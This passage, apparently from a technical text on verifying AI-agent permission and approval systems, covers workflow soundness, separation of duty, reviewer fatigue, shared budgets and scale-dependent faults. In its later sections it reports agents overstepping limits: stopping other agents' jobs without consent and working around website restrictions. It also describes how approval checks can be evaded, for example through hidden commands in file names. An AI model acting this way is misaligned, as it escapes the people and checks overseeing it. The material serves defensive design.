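Adding new kinds of event to the model is also worthwhile, because checking more agents will not reveal a fault that depends on an event the model leaves out. Vlad's *The write your agents lost* describes an agent that stalls while it has the exclusive right to change a document. The system takes the right away so that others can work. Hours later the agent resumes and saves its old changes. If nobody has edited the document in the meantime, the version number still matches and the system accepts them. This can happen with one agent, one stall and one recovery. Parakhin's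 printed specification assumes that no agent crashes while its copy is Modified, and it has no recovery step, so even a check with a hundred agents would miss the fault.

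## Checking approval and oversight workflows

An oversight workflow is the series of steps by which people or other reviewers approve, refuse or escalate an agent's request. Businesses have long used similar processes for purchase orders and insurance claims, so there is a large body of theory on whether checking that one or two requests can finish is enough to show that any number can. Designers have to check separately that each approval applies to the right request and comes from a different person. None of these checks shows whether reviewers have time to read what they approve.

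### An approval flow as a workflow net

Suppose an agent's message to a client needs a risk review and a legal review, done in parallel. A workflow net represents this process as steps that move tokens between places. Each request begins as one token in a start place, and a step can happen only if every place it takes a token from has one. The net has one end place, and every place and step lies on some route from start to end.

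| Step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| Submit | Start | Risk waiting and legal waiting |
| Risk reviewer decides | Risk waiting | Risk yes or risk no |
| Risk review times out and escalates | Risk waiting | Risk escalated |
| Senior reviewer decides | Risk escalated | Risk yes or risk no |
| Join | Risk yes and legal yes | Cleared |
| Execute | Cleared | End |
| Reject | One risk verdict and one legal verdict, at least one of them "no" | End |

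The legal review has the same steps as the risk review. As van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues explain in *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, a net is sound if it meets three conditions with one request in progress:

- From every reachable state, the request can still reach the end.
- When it does, no tokens remain anywhere else.
- Every step can happen in some run.

With k requests, the main condition is that from every reachable state, all k can still finish with nothing left over. This is weaker than the liveness properties described earlier because it requires only that finishing remains possible.

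The net above is sound for any number of requests because each request creates one risk token and one legal token, each token can always become a verdict, and for every pair of verdicts there is a step that can take it.

### A refusal rule that works for only one request

Designers may want a refusal to end a request at once. If the refusing step only moves its own token to the end, the other review's token stays behind, and a check with one request finds this. Making a refusal clear all waiting reviews fixes the problem for one request, but with two requests, refusing one also clears the other's reviews.

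*Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues) gives an example of this kind. Each request splits into two branches, and one step can end the process by removing every token still in the branches. If two requests are in progress, this step can leave one token at the end and none anywhere else, so the other request is lost. The paper also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every net with such cancelling steps, whether it is sound for every number of requests. Earlier researchers had proved the same for a single request.

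Even a net without cancelling steps can fail with two requests. In an example from van der Aalst and colleagues, the net has two routes of three steps each, and a single request always finishes the route it starts. With two requests, the first step of route A can happen twice, followed by the second step of route A and then the second step of route B. After that, no step is possible. The net also fails for every larger number of requests.

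One of the 604 process models in the software company SAP's reference collection had a similar fault. It mixed up job vacancies with applications for them, so it deadlocked when several people applied for the same job. An approval flow would have this fault if the risk team reviewed every request but the legal team issued only one approval per project.

### Covering every number of requests

Van Hee, Sidorova and Voorhoeve proved in *Generalised Soundness of Workflow Nets Is Decidable* (2004) that an algorithm can decide whether a net without cancelling steps is sound for every number of requests. *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the net. Checking soundness for one fixed number of requests can be harder. That problem is EXPSPACE-complete,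 so it may need exponentially growing memory. One reason for the difference is that when many requests are in progress, a step that lacks a token can use one from another request. The order of steps then matters less, and the algorithm can work largely with totals.

Their results also help with choosing bounds. If a net is unsound for some number of requests, the smallest such number is at most exponential in the size of the net, which can still be far too large to check. But if a net is sound for one request and for 20, it is sound for every number in between. For 19, suppose one of the 20 requests finishes while the others wait at the start. The remaining 19 can always finish, whatever they do next, because the net is sound for 20.

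Checking one request is enough for a free-choice net, because a free-choice net that is sound for one request is sound for any number. In such a net, any two steps that compete for a token take their tokens from exactly the same places, so a choice never depends on what is happening elsewhere. *Verifying generalised and structural soundness of workflow nets via relaxations* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) examined 1,382 free-choice nets of business processes modelled with IBM software. In 405 of them, a single request could put two tokens in the same place, which makes a free-choice net unsound. Checking one request would therefore find a fault in at least 29% of these designs.

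The approval net above is not free-choice, because a risk "yes" can go to the join step or the reject step, depending on the legal verdict. It would become free-choice if both risk verdicts went into one place called "risk done", both legal verdicts went into another, and a later step chose freely between executing and rejecting. Checking one request would then establish soundness for any number of requests, but the model could no longer show whether the system respects refusals.

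For other nets, failures can begin at any number of requests. Blondin and colleagues built nets that are sound for fewer than c requests and unsound for c, with c ranging from 1 to 40. Two established tools began to time out at c = 5 and c = 8, partly because the researchers deliberately encoded the nets to multiply their states. A test that lets tokens split into fractions took less than five seconds on every net. A net that fails this test is unsound for some number of requests, but a net that passes may also be unsound.

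### An approval joined to the wrong request

Soundness does not guarantee that the system respects refusals, because the tokens in a basic workflow net are all alike. Suppose two requests receive these verdicts:

| | Risk review | Legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Request A | Yes | No |
| Request B | No | Yes |

The system should reject both requests. But the join step can combine A's risk approval with B's legal approval, so one request goes ahead. The reject step then takes the two refusals and ends the other request. Both tokens reach the end, so this mix-up does not make the net unsound.

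Software can combine approvals from different requests if it looks up the latest approval for an agent instead of the approval for a particular request. To find this fault, the model must give each request an identity and include the invariant that a request executes only if both reviewers approved that same request. The shortest counterexample has six steps: the submissions of requests A and B, A's risk approval, B's legal approval, the join that combines those approvals, and the execution. Two requests are enough to find the fault because the bad join uses verdicts from only two, so it would still happen if any others were removed from the run.

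### One person controlling two agents

Separation of duty is the rule that different people must carry out certain steps, such as requesting a payment and approving it. This rule is easier to enforce incorrectly when agents carry out the steps. For example, if Alice controls both a purchasing agent and a reviewing agent, and the system checks only that the two agents are different, Alice can use the reviewing agent to approve her own payment request.

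The smallest instance of this fault has two agents and one person, who owns both. A model that leaves out people or gives every agent a different owner cannot show the fault, however many agents it includes.

The invariant should compare the people at the start of the two agents' delegation chains. An agent can have several sources of authority, and its record may list only one, so the invariant should require that no person is a source for both agents.

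### Whether enough people are available

Strict separation rules can also leave nobody able to finish a request. The workflow satisfiability problem asks whether it is possible to assign an authorised person to every step without breaking any rule. Gutin, Kratsch and Wahlström (2014), in *Polynomial Kernels and User Reductions for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, give a small example, shown here as an approval flow:

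| Step | Authorised people |
|---|---|
| Draft | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Submit | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Approve | 1 and 6 |

The same person must draft and submit a request, and someone else must approve it. Only person 1 can both draft and submit, so person 6 must approve. If person 6 is away, no request can finish, even though five people remain.

A request can get stuck even when everyone is present. If person 2 drafts it, nobody can submit it, because person 2 is not authorised to. A system that lets people choose their own tasks therefore has to solve the problem again before each assignment, treating earlier assignments as fixed. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) explains this requirement.

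Wang and Li showed in 2010 that the problem is probably intractable in general, even for workflows with few steps. They also showed that it is manageable for short workflows if the rules only require certain steps to be done by the same person or by different people.

Any valid assignment uses at most as many people as there are steps, so a workflow with four steps never needs more than four people, but it is hard to know which four of, say, 500 employees to include. Gutin and colleagues describe a class of rules for which an efficient procedure can reduce the list of employees to at most as many people as steps without changing whether a valid assignment exists. This class includes rules that require different people or the same person for two steps, and limits on how many steps one person may do. It excludes rules such as "whoever executes the request must also have done at least one of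 the reviews". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient procedure for rules like this can always reduce the list even to a number of people polynomial in the number of steps.

A designer who does not yet know the reviewers can test the rules with as many hypothetical people as there are steps, each authorised for every step. If there is no valid way to assign these people to the steps, adding more people will not help. This test works for rules that treat people as interchangeable. *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (2015) reports that all the constraints in the American standard for role-based access control do this. Agents with different owners are not interchangeable under a separation rule, so the designer should count people instead of agents.

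### Quorums of reviewers

Some requests need approval from q of n reviewers. Such a request should fail once n − q + 1 reviewers have refused it, because too few then remain to approve it. Suppose the designer instead makes it fail after q refusals:

| Approvals needed | Correct number of refusals | Mistaken number | Result of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | No fault |
| 2 of 4 | 3 | 2 | If reviewers split evenly, the outcome depends on who answers first |
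| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | Three approvals and two refusals leave the request undecided |

A check that covers only the case where two of three reviewers must approve would miss this mistake. Threshold automata, described earlier, can cover all values of q and n at once if reviewers cannot withdraw their votes.

Quorums can also leave approvals unused. If two of three approvals are enough, the third may arrive after the request has gone ahead. If the system does not record which request an approval belongs to, the next request needs only one approval of its own. After two requests, there can be two spare approvals, so a third request can go ahead without review. Checking an invariant about approvals reveals this fault only if the check covers at least two requests, but a soundness check finds it with one, because the unused approval remains as a token after the request ends.

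### When requests arrive faster than people can review them

Tokens in a workflow net can wait forever, so a net can be sound for any number of requests even if there are far too few reviewers to keep up. Suppose 200 agents each make three requests an hour, and five reviewers can each handle 60 an hour. The agents make 600 requests an hour and the reviewers handle 300, so the backlog grows by 300 an hour and reaches 2,400 after an eight-hour day.

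If requests time out, the timeout rule eventually decides half of them. If each request needs both a risk review and a legal review, at most 150 of the 600 requests an hour can get both, and the timeout rule decides most of the other 450.

With one review per request, the possible timeout rules have very different effects:

- **Approve:** about 300 actions an hour go ahead without review.
- **Refuse:** half of the agents' requests fail, and agents that try again make the queue longer.
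- **Escalate:** senior reviewers receive 300 requests an hour, enough work for five more people.

A model can show what a timeout rule allows if it lets a timeout happen at any moment. If silence counts as approval, one request is enough to produce an action that nobody approved. Finding out how often this happens takes arithmetic or a simulation. At these rates, five reviewers can keep up with 100 agents if each request needs one review, or 50 agents if each needs two. A check with three agents does not reveal either limit.

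Designers can add reviewers to a net as tokens that a request takes and later returns. *Soundness for resource-constrained workflow nets is decidable* (2013) shows that an algorithm can still check soundness for nets with limited resources. Such a check can find a deadlock in which two requests each hold one reviewer and wait for the other's, but it does not measure how long requests wait.

### How carefully people review requests

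Even when reviewers have time, they may not read every request carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

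Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer.

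That reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. A second review may therefore add much less protection than it appears to in a workflow diagram.

These rates make the capacity problem worse. A reviewer who handles 60 requests an hour reaches the 50th within the first hour. If reviewers caught 17% of dangerous requests up to that point and 5% afterwards, they would catch about 6% of those they saw over an eight-hour day. In the example with 200 agents and one review per request, reviewers see only half of the requests. If the rest are approved automatically when they time out, the workflow would stop about 3% of dangerous requests. This is only a rough illustration, because dedicated reviewers may do better than testers who were busy with other work.

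Sometimes an agent acts without a person seeing the request. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created rules approving certain commands in advance, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. They also found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action automatically, without telling the user, when its setting was "Needs approval". A realistic model should include standing and automatic approvals as separate steps.

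People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, since users may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

In some models, reviewers refuse every harmful request. The designer can test how much depends on this assumption by letting reviewers approve anything and rerunning the check. Narrowing should still hold, because an approval should not add to an agent's authority. If an invariant against irreversible harm now fails, the design needs a limit that reviewers cannot override.

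## Looking for failures that need large numbers

Most of the faults described so far need only a few agents, but some designs fail only when there are many. Five reviewers, for example, may keep up with 100 agents but not with 200. A designer can often spot such a design by reading its rules, and can then shrink the numbers in it until the failure fits in a small model. Five questions help:

1. Does any property count or add something up across agents?
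2. Does any constant need to grow with the number of agents?
3. Do agents share something of fixed capacity, such as a budget, a log or a team of reviewers?
4. Do agents have identities that are ordered or that the system can reuse?
5. Does the pattern of connections change as the system grows?

If every answer is no, faults are likely to involve only a few agents, and the single-step method or a cutoff theorem has a good chance of covering the rest. If any answer is yes, the design may still be sound, but a passing check with three agents is weak evidence about a system with 1,000.

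### Limits for each agent and limits in total

Suppose each agent may take at most three high-risk actions a day. This invariant applies to each agent separately, so it can hold for any number of agents. But 1,000 agents can take 3,000 high-risk actions a day without any of them exceeding its limit.

If the organisation can tolerate only 20 such actions a day, the design fails with seven agents, which can take 21. Six agents can take only 18, so a check with six would pass even if the designer had included the total as an invariant. With a limit of p actions per agent and a tolerable total of T, the smallest number of agents that can exceed the total is ⌊T/p⌋ + 1. For p = 3:

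| Tolerable total | Agents needed to exceed it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 7 |
| 100 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 334 |

No rule in this design enforces the total, so the designer can set the total to five in the model and find the fault with two agents. Noticing that the total needs an invariant is harder, and without that invariant, even a larger search would not find the fault.

The Agent Control Protocol has this gap. In one experiment, Fernandez tested one, two, three and five agents sending identical requests for the same resource. The checkpoint approved two requests from each agent before escalating and then denying the rest, so the agents obtained 2, 4, 6 and 10 approvals in total. Fernandez regards this as a good result because agents gain nothing extra by coordinating. But at the same rate 1,000 agents would obtain 2,000 approvals, and anyone able to register new agents could obtain as many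 as they liked. Fernandez accepts that the protocol needs coordination across agents where one adversary controls several identities.

### A bound that grows with the number of agents

The same protocol shows how a constant can depend on the number of agents. In the two-agent run described earlier, the shared ledger could fill up before the checkpoint denied anything. Fernandez gives this condition for avoiding the problem:

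ledger bound ≥ flood threshold × number of agents + δ

Here δ is at least 1, which leaves room for a request after the agents reach the threshold. With a threshold of four, ten agents need a ledger of at least 41 entries and 1,000 agents need 4,001.

A search becomes impractical long before that, because each new agent adds four ledger entries and also six kinds of request that any entry could contain. The estimate used earlier for the size of Fernandez's runs gives these figures:

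| Agents | Smallest ledger bound | Approximate number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 75,000 |
| 2 | 9 | 45 billion |
| 3 | 13 | 1.8 × 10^17 |

Even then, one agent can use up another's share, so it is better to remove the shared bound from the model. The flood rule depends only on how many requests an agent has made, and requests beyond the threshold make no difference, so the model can give each agent a counter that stops at four. If nothing else connects the agents, checking one of them is enough for any property of a single agent.

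The condition also matters for the real system if its log has a fixed size. A log with room for 1,000 entries satisfies the condition for 249 agents but not for 250. The designer has to decide whether the checkpoint refuses every request when the log is full or approves requests without recording them. A model with a log of one or two entries is enough to compare the consequences.

### One budget shared by many agents

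A limit on the agents' total spending requires a shared budget. In the simplest design, an agent reads the remaining amount, checks that it is large enough, and writes back the reduced amount. Zhu and Wang point out that two agents that have lost contact can each read "1", spend one unit and write "0". The final record looks correct although the agents have spent two units. If 1,000 agents do the same, they spend 1,000 units, but a check with two agents is enough to find the fault.

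Narrowing does not prevent this, as noted earlier. Zhu and Wang's solution is to treat each unit of budget as an object that is in exactly one place. At every moment,

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

A reserved unit is set aside for an action the system has not yet sent. The unit moves to quarantine once the action might have happened, and becomes committed when the system confirms that the action happened. If nobody can establish the outcome, an administrator can write the unit off as forfeited. Every step moves units without copying them, so the equation holds for any number of agents and units.

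This inductive proof gives much more assurance about scale than the search of 16,592 states, which covered two units and two actors. To limit real spending, the design also needs further assumptions, such as that agents have no other route to the payment service and that no action costs more than the amount reserved for it.

The small checks were still useful for testing the rules. One of Zhu and Wang's models covers agents that combine budgets from several sources. In a deliberately broken version, an agent could combine budgets using out-of-date certificates that covered some of the same units, which turned four units into eight.

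Zhu and Wang also prove that no protocol can always let agents spend a shared unit while they are out of contact. Suppose two agents lose contact when one unit remains and neither owns it. If each must approve a request when the other receives none, both will approve when both receive requests, because neither can tell whether the other has received one. Together they would overspend the budget. To prevent this, the system must assign the unit to one agent in advance or sometimes refuse a payment that the budget could cover.

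Dividing the budget in advance can cause a different failure when there are many workers. If 25 workers share $500 equally, each has $20. With 26 workers, each has less than $20, so nobody can make a $20 payment, even though $500 would cover 25 such payments. Checking an invariant against overspending will not detect this. The designer should also require that some worker can pay while enough budget remains, and then check three workers with a budget of two payments, which reproduces the failure at a small size.

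### Reused identities and extra layers

Most models give every agent a different number, which hides faults that arise when a real system runs out of numbers. Suppose a system numbers its agents from 0 to 255 and then starts again, so the 257th agent gets the same number as the first. If the first agent is gone but its approvals remain, the new agent can use them. A model with two numbers and three agents, created one after another, is large enough to show this.

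Random identifiers reduce the problem but do not remove it. If the system picks 32-bit identifiers at random, the chance that at least two of 1,000 agents share one is about 1 in 8,600. With 100,000 agents, it is about 69%. The model should then allow two agents to share an identifier, unless the system checks for duplicates.

Growth can also change who delegates to whom. Suppose a planner can manage ten workers, and the system adds a layer of managers when it needs an eleventh, which makes delegation chains longer. In the earlier example of a grant issued during a revocation, a service that checked only an agent's grant and that grant's parent failed once the chain reached a helper. That fault involves four participants, but in this system it could not occur until there were eleven workers. If the model limits the planner to one worker, the extra layer appears with two workers.

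### Large-instance faults in real software

A classic error in binary search appears only in very large arrays. To find the middle of a range, the program adds the positions of the range's two ends and divides by two. If the program uses signed 32-bit integers, the largest number it can represent is 2,147,483,647. In an array of more than 2^30 elements (about 1.07 billion), the sum can exceed this limit and become negative.

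A model that uses ordinary mathematical integers would never show this error, because those integers have no maximum. But if the designer models integers with a maximum of 7, five elements are enough to show it. The positions run from 0 to 4, and a search for the last element eventually adds 4 and 4, which exceeds the maximum.

TimSort, the standard sorting method for objects in Java, had a less obvious fault. Stijn de Gouw and colleagues found it in 2015 while trying to prove the program correct. TimSort divides an array into sorted runs and keeps a list of their lengths. It reserved space for the list assuming that each length was greater than the sum of the next two. Merging runs could break this assumption, and on some arrays with tens of millions of elements the list outgrew its space and the program crashed.

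The assumption itself can fail in a much smaller array. Suppose the run lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, TimSort merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. Now 120 is less than 80 + 45, but the faulty version checked only the last three lengths and missed this. These runs contain 275 elements in all, so a check of the assumption could find the fault in a small array. A check that looked only for crashes would need an enormous one. Designers of permission systems should likewise turn their reasons for a fixed capacity into invariants.

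Similar problems occur in clusters of machines. Gunawi (2015) describes "scalability bugs" in cloud software, which small tests cannot catch because they appear only when the system runs at scale. Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues (2017) warn in the subtitle of *Scalability Bugs* that even a test with 100 machines may not be enough. They propose replaying large deployments on a single machine because testing at full scale is difficult and expensive.

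Some of these faults affect speed. UCSC OSPO's *ScaleBugs* (2023) describes one in the database Apache Ignite, where a fix for another fault increased the time to insert 30,000 entries from about 1 second to about 130.

A slowdown can become a permission fault when it crosses a time limit. Suppose a revocation service compares every pair of grants, at 10 microseconds per comparison, and a supervisor restarts any revocation that takes more than a minute. With 100 grants, the 10,000 comparisons take a tenth of a second. Above about 2,450 grants, the service never finishes, and agents keep authority that the user has withdrawn.

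Gunawi's point about small tests applies here if the tests run the real software. A model with one grant can still expose the danger if it lets the supervisor restart the revocation at any moment, because the checker then finds a run in which the revocation restarts forever. Measurements of the real service can show how many grants it takes to cause this.

### How large the smallest failure can be

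Even agents with small counters and simple rules can fail only at scale. Suppose each agent starts with one credit, and two agents holding the same number can pool their credits, so that one has double and the other has none. An agent that collects 1,024 credits gains access to a restricted tool. Each agent has only 12 possible states: 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024.

With 1,023 agents there are too few credits for anyone to gain access, but with 1,024 agents somebody can. Until one of the 1,024 agents has 1,024 credits, some two of them can always pool. Otherwise, at most one agent would hold each power of two from 1 to 512, and the total would be at most 1,023 credits. Ten more states would raise the threshold to 1,048,576 agents.

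A designer can find this fault without modelling 1,024 agents. The designer lists the states agents can start in, then repeatedly adds every state that can result when two agents in listed states meet. In this example, the list begins with 1, gains 2 and 0, then 4, and reaches 1,024 after ten rounds. The method works because separate groups of agents can produce the two states needed for each meeting. By the same argument, if agents have q states and all start in the same one, 2^(q−1) agents are enough to reach any state that some number of agents can reach. Both the method and this bound require that agents are interchangeable and interact only in pairs, with no central service.

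In theory, thresholds can be even larger when the question is what a whole group eventually decides. In a population protocol, interchangeable agents with a fixed number of states meet in random pairs until they all settle on an answer, such as whether there are at least k of them. *Population Protocols* (2021) conjectured that the largest possible k grows only exponentially with the number of states. Czerner (2022), in *Leaderless Population Protocols Decide Double-exponential Thresholds*, disproved this by constructing protocols that need a number of states only proportional to n to decide a threshold of at least 2^(2^n) agents. For n = 5, that is more than four billion agents.

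The construction has several levels of counters. Two counters that can each reach k can together act as one that reaches k², so the limit is squared at each level, giving 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. *Lower Bounds on the State Complexity of Population Protocols* (Czerner, Esparza and Leroux, 2021) had already shown that thresholds cannot grow faster than doubly exponentially when all the agents are interchangeable.

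These extreme thresholds are less of a concern for access rules. In Czerner's protocols, no agent's state ever guarantees that the group has reached the threshold. If an invariant forbids any single agent from entering a particular state, the limit of 2^(q−1) applies instead. The larger thresholds matter for designs in which many agents gradually settle on a shared decision. The protocols that reach them are carefully engineered, so they show that such thresholds are possible but not how often they occur in ordinary designs.

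Some designs keep switching between passing and failing as the number of agents grows. Suppose agents review each other's work in pairs, each agent takes part in one review, and the task ends when everyone has finished. Any even number of agents can finish, but an odd number leaves one agent without a partner, so the task never ends. Testing 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents would miss this failure, so checking consecutive sizes is safer.

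Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, call a number a cutoff if every larger group has some way for all its members to finish. The review example has no cutoff of this kind. It does have one under the definition used earlier, because checking each size up to three already reveals a failure. Horn and Sangnier prove that an algorithm can decide whether their kind of cutoff exists for agents that interact in pairs. If one participant follows its own program, as a coordinator would, the time needed can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The problem is much easier if there is no such participant and either agent can play either part in each interaction.

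### Agents that behave differently in large teams

In the models above, agents follow fixed rules, but language models may act differently when they work in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that used the same language model. Each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases, but the instructions also included a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

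With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice harm and try to fix it, and these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. When the agents built a news recommender instead, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so the effect depends heavily on the task. Both tasks used teams of nine, so the study gives no evidence that larger teams do worse than smaller ones.

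*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) varied the team size. In one environment, each agent ran jobs for a different researcher, and all the agents shared a computing budget that was too small for every job. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. The jobs and budgets also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop.

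GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other agents' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

An exhaustive check already covers such changes in behaviour if the model lets every agent, at any time, do nothing or take any action that the permission system allows. An invariant that holds in this model holds however the agents act. If the designer leaves out an action because a cooperative agent would never take it, the check no longer gives this assurance. In the shared-budget environment, a check could find the interference only if the model included the step "stop another agent's job", and two agents would then be enough.

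Agents that use the same language model may also make the same choice at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents shared limited capacity for completing jobs. Groups running the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each received a different number. Different numbers barely changed how often agents chose the main option overall, so the improvement probably came from spreading their choices better within each group. In a permission system, coincidences such as simultaneous requests for the last unit of a budget may therefore be common, and a designer should not dismiss a counterexample just because it needs several agents to make the same choice.

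Liveness properties need more care because they usually assume that somebody eventually acts. The assumption that someone will report a faulty grant may be reasonable with four agents and wrong with 16 if most of them do nothing. The designer can rerun the check without assuming that ordinary agents act, relying only on a named agent or an automatic timeout. Experiments give some support for naming an agent. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a designated safety lead, combined with a written safety specification, was the most reliable way to close the gap. Teams with a lead also did better at every size that Paliskara and colleagues tested. But the lead can also fail to act, so a property such as "a revoked agent eventually stops" should depend only on the permission software.

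## Connecting the checked model to the running system

Even a proof that covers any number of agents applies only to the model. In the corrected mail model, a worker cannot send a message after the user revokes its grant. If the real worker can also run shell commands, it may be able to send mail without going through the permission system, and checking the model with more agents would not reveal this. A claim about the deployed system therefore needs separate evidence that the software behaves like the model.

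### Where agent deployments depart from the model

Most models assume that every action passes through the permission check. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval before actions such as opening Gmail, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. Some tools have no check at all. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools without authentication. Agents may also try to get around a check that stops them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction.

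Software can also enforce a weaker rule than the user intended. In an example from Wei and Xiong, the instruction to send a particular summary to Alice becomes a credential that allows sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each component works as designed, but none of them stops the agent from sending a different document to someone else.

If the user's intention exists only in ordinary language, there may be no precise rule to enforce. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that neither correctness nor usefulness "can be algorithmically defined" for complex, multi-purpose AI systems. A designer can prove that mail goes only to approved addresses, but not that the user would have wanted each message.

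The running system can also differ from the model in how it handles stored data and repeated requests. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can outlast an agent's access to its source. Checking cannot reveal this problem if the model discards a file's contents after the agent reads it. They also note that a retry can repeat an action whose outcome is unknown, which checking cannot reveal if every reply in the model arrives.

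Finally, a change to the deployment can make the result out of date. If a team adds a mail tool that does not consult the permission system, the result still holds for the model but not for the deployment.

### Faults in systems with machine-checked proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, provide the best evidence on where such gaps occur. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. The developers had proved properties of the working code as well as the design. Fonseca and colleagues still found 16 faults:

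| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A duplicated message overwrites newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success although the prover crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing requires each request to run only once |

The researchers found no protocol faults in the verified systems, although they looked specifically for them during more than eight months of work. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol faults. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have prevented faults in the parts they covered.

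Several of the faults could easily occur in a permission system. Chapar's verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can deliver a message twice, and they applied the update each time it arrived. If a permission server did this with a message that creates a grant, a late duplicate could restore a grant that the user had revoked. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not stop clients from putting them inside a command's arguments, so one request could make the server run several commands. An agent could exploit a similar fault by getting approval to read a file whose name contains a hidden second command. A model that treats each request as a single object would not show this fault.

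The specification fault resembles the vacuous properties discussed earlier. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against running a request twice, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers did not regard this as a bug because they had not meant the specification to guarantee that protection, but a user who assumed it did would have been wrong.

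Code generated from a verified program once crashed because it ran out of stack memory when one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not rule this out because it did not cover memory use, and a bounded check of the protocol would have missed it for the same reason.

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 faults. They designed the tests after finding the faults, so this result doesn't measure how well the tests detect new ones. The approach is still useful because it concentrates on a few hundred lines of connecting code. It also checks that the verifier can fail by giving it a false claim to reject.

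A recent case follows the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes random tests of a version of the zlib compression library verified in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs. A passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026) attributes a second fault, which allowed a denial of service, to a missing specification.

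Agent permission systems have less assurance than any of these. Of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 11 base their policies on formal methods, but none has verified the code that enforces them. They argue that verifying this code would be worthwhile because it is a relatively small part of an agent.

### Replaying counterexamples and checking recorded runs

A counterexample can be turned into a test of the real software. For the mail model, the tester would delegate, request, approve, revoke and then try to send the message. If it goes out, the real software has the fault too. Kuppe reports in *Trace Validation* that translating counterexamples by hand was straightforward for CCF, a Microsoft framework for running confidential services. Zheng and colleagues confirmed some of their findings about agent protocols by running similar tests.

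A design that passes its check produces no counterexamples to try on the real system, but testers can get them from deliberately broken versions of the model. If removing one rule from the model lets a helper act after revocation, the tester can try the same steps on the real system, which should block the helper's action. The result shows whether the software contains the rule that the model relies on.

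Trace validation starts from what the software did and asks whether the model allows it. Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues, in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*, describe four steps:

1. Each machine records the relevant events.
2. A program merges the records into one log.
3. TLC generates the behaviours that fit the log.
4. TLC checks whether the specification allows at least one of them.

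Suppose the merged log shows delegate, request, approve, revoke and send, in that order. The corrected mail model does not allow this sequence, so validation fails. But if the revocation service keeps no log, the merged log contains only delegate, request, approve and send, which the model allows, so the same faulty run passes. The log therefore needs to include every event that could make a later action improper, and the merge must put events from different machines in the right order.

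Kuppe reports that the method needed only about a dozen traces to find two significant data-loss problems in CCF, among other discrepancies. Merz reports on several distributed programs, each of which differed from its specification. A discrepancy is not always a fault in the software, since the specification may be wrong or out of date, but either way the model checked earlier did not match the real system.

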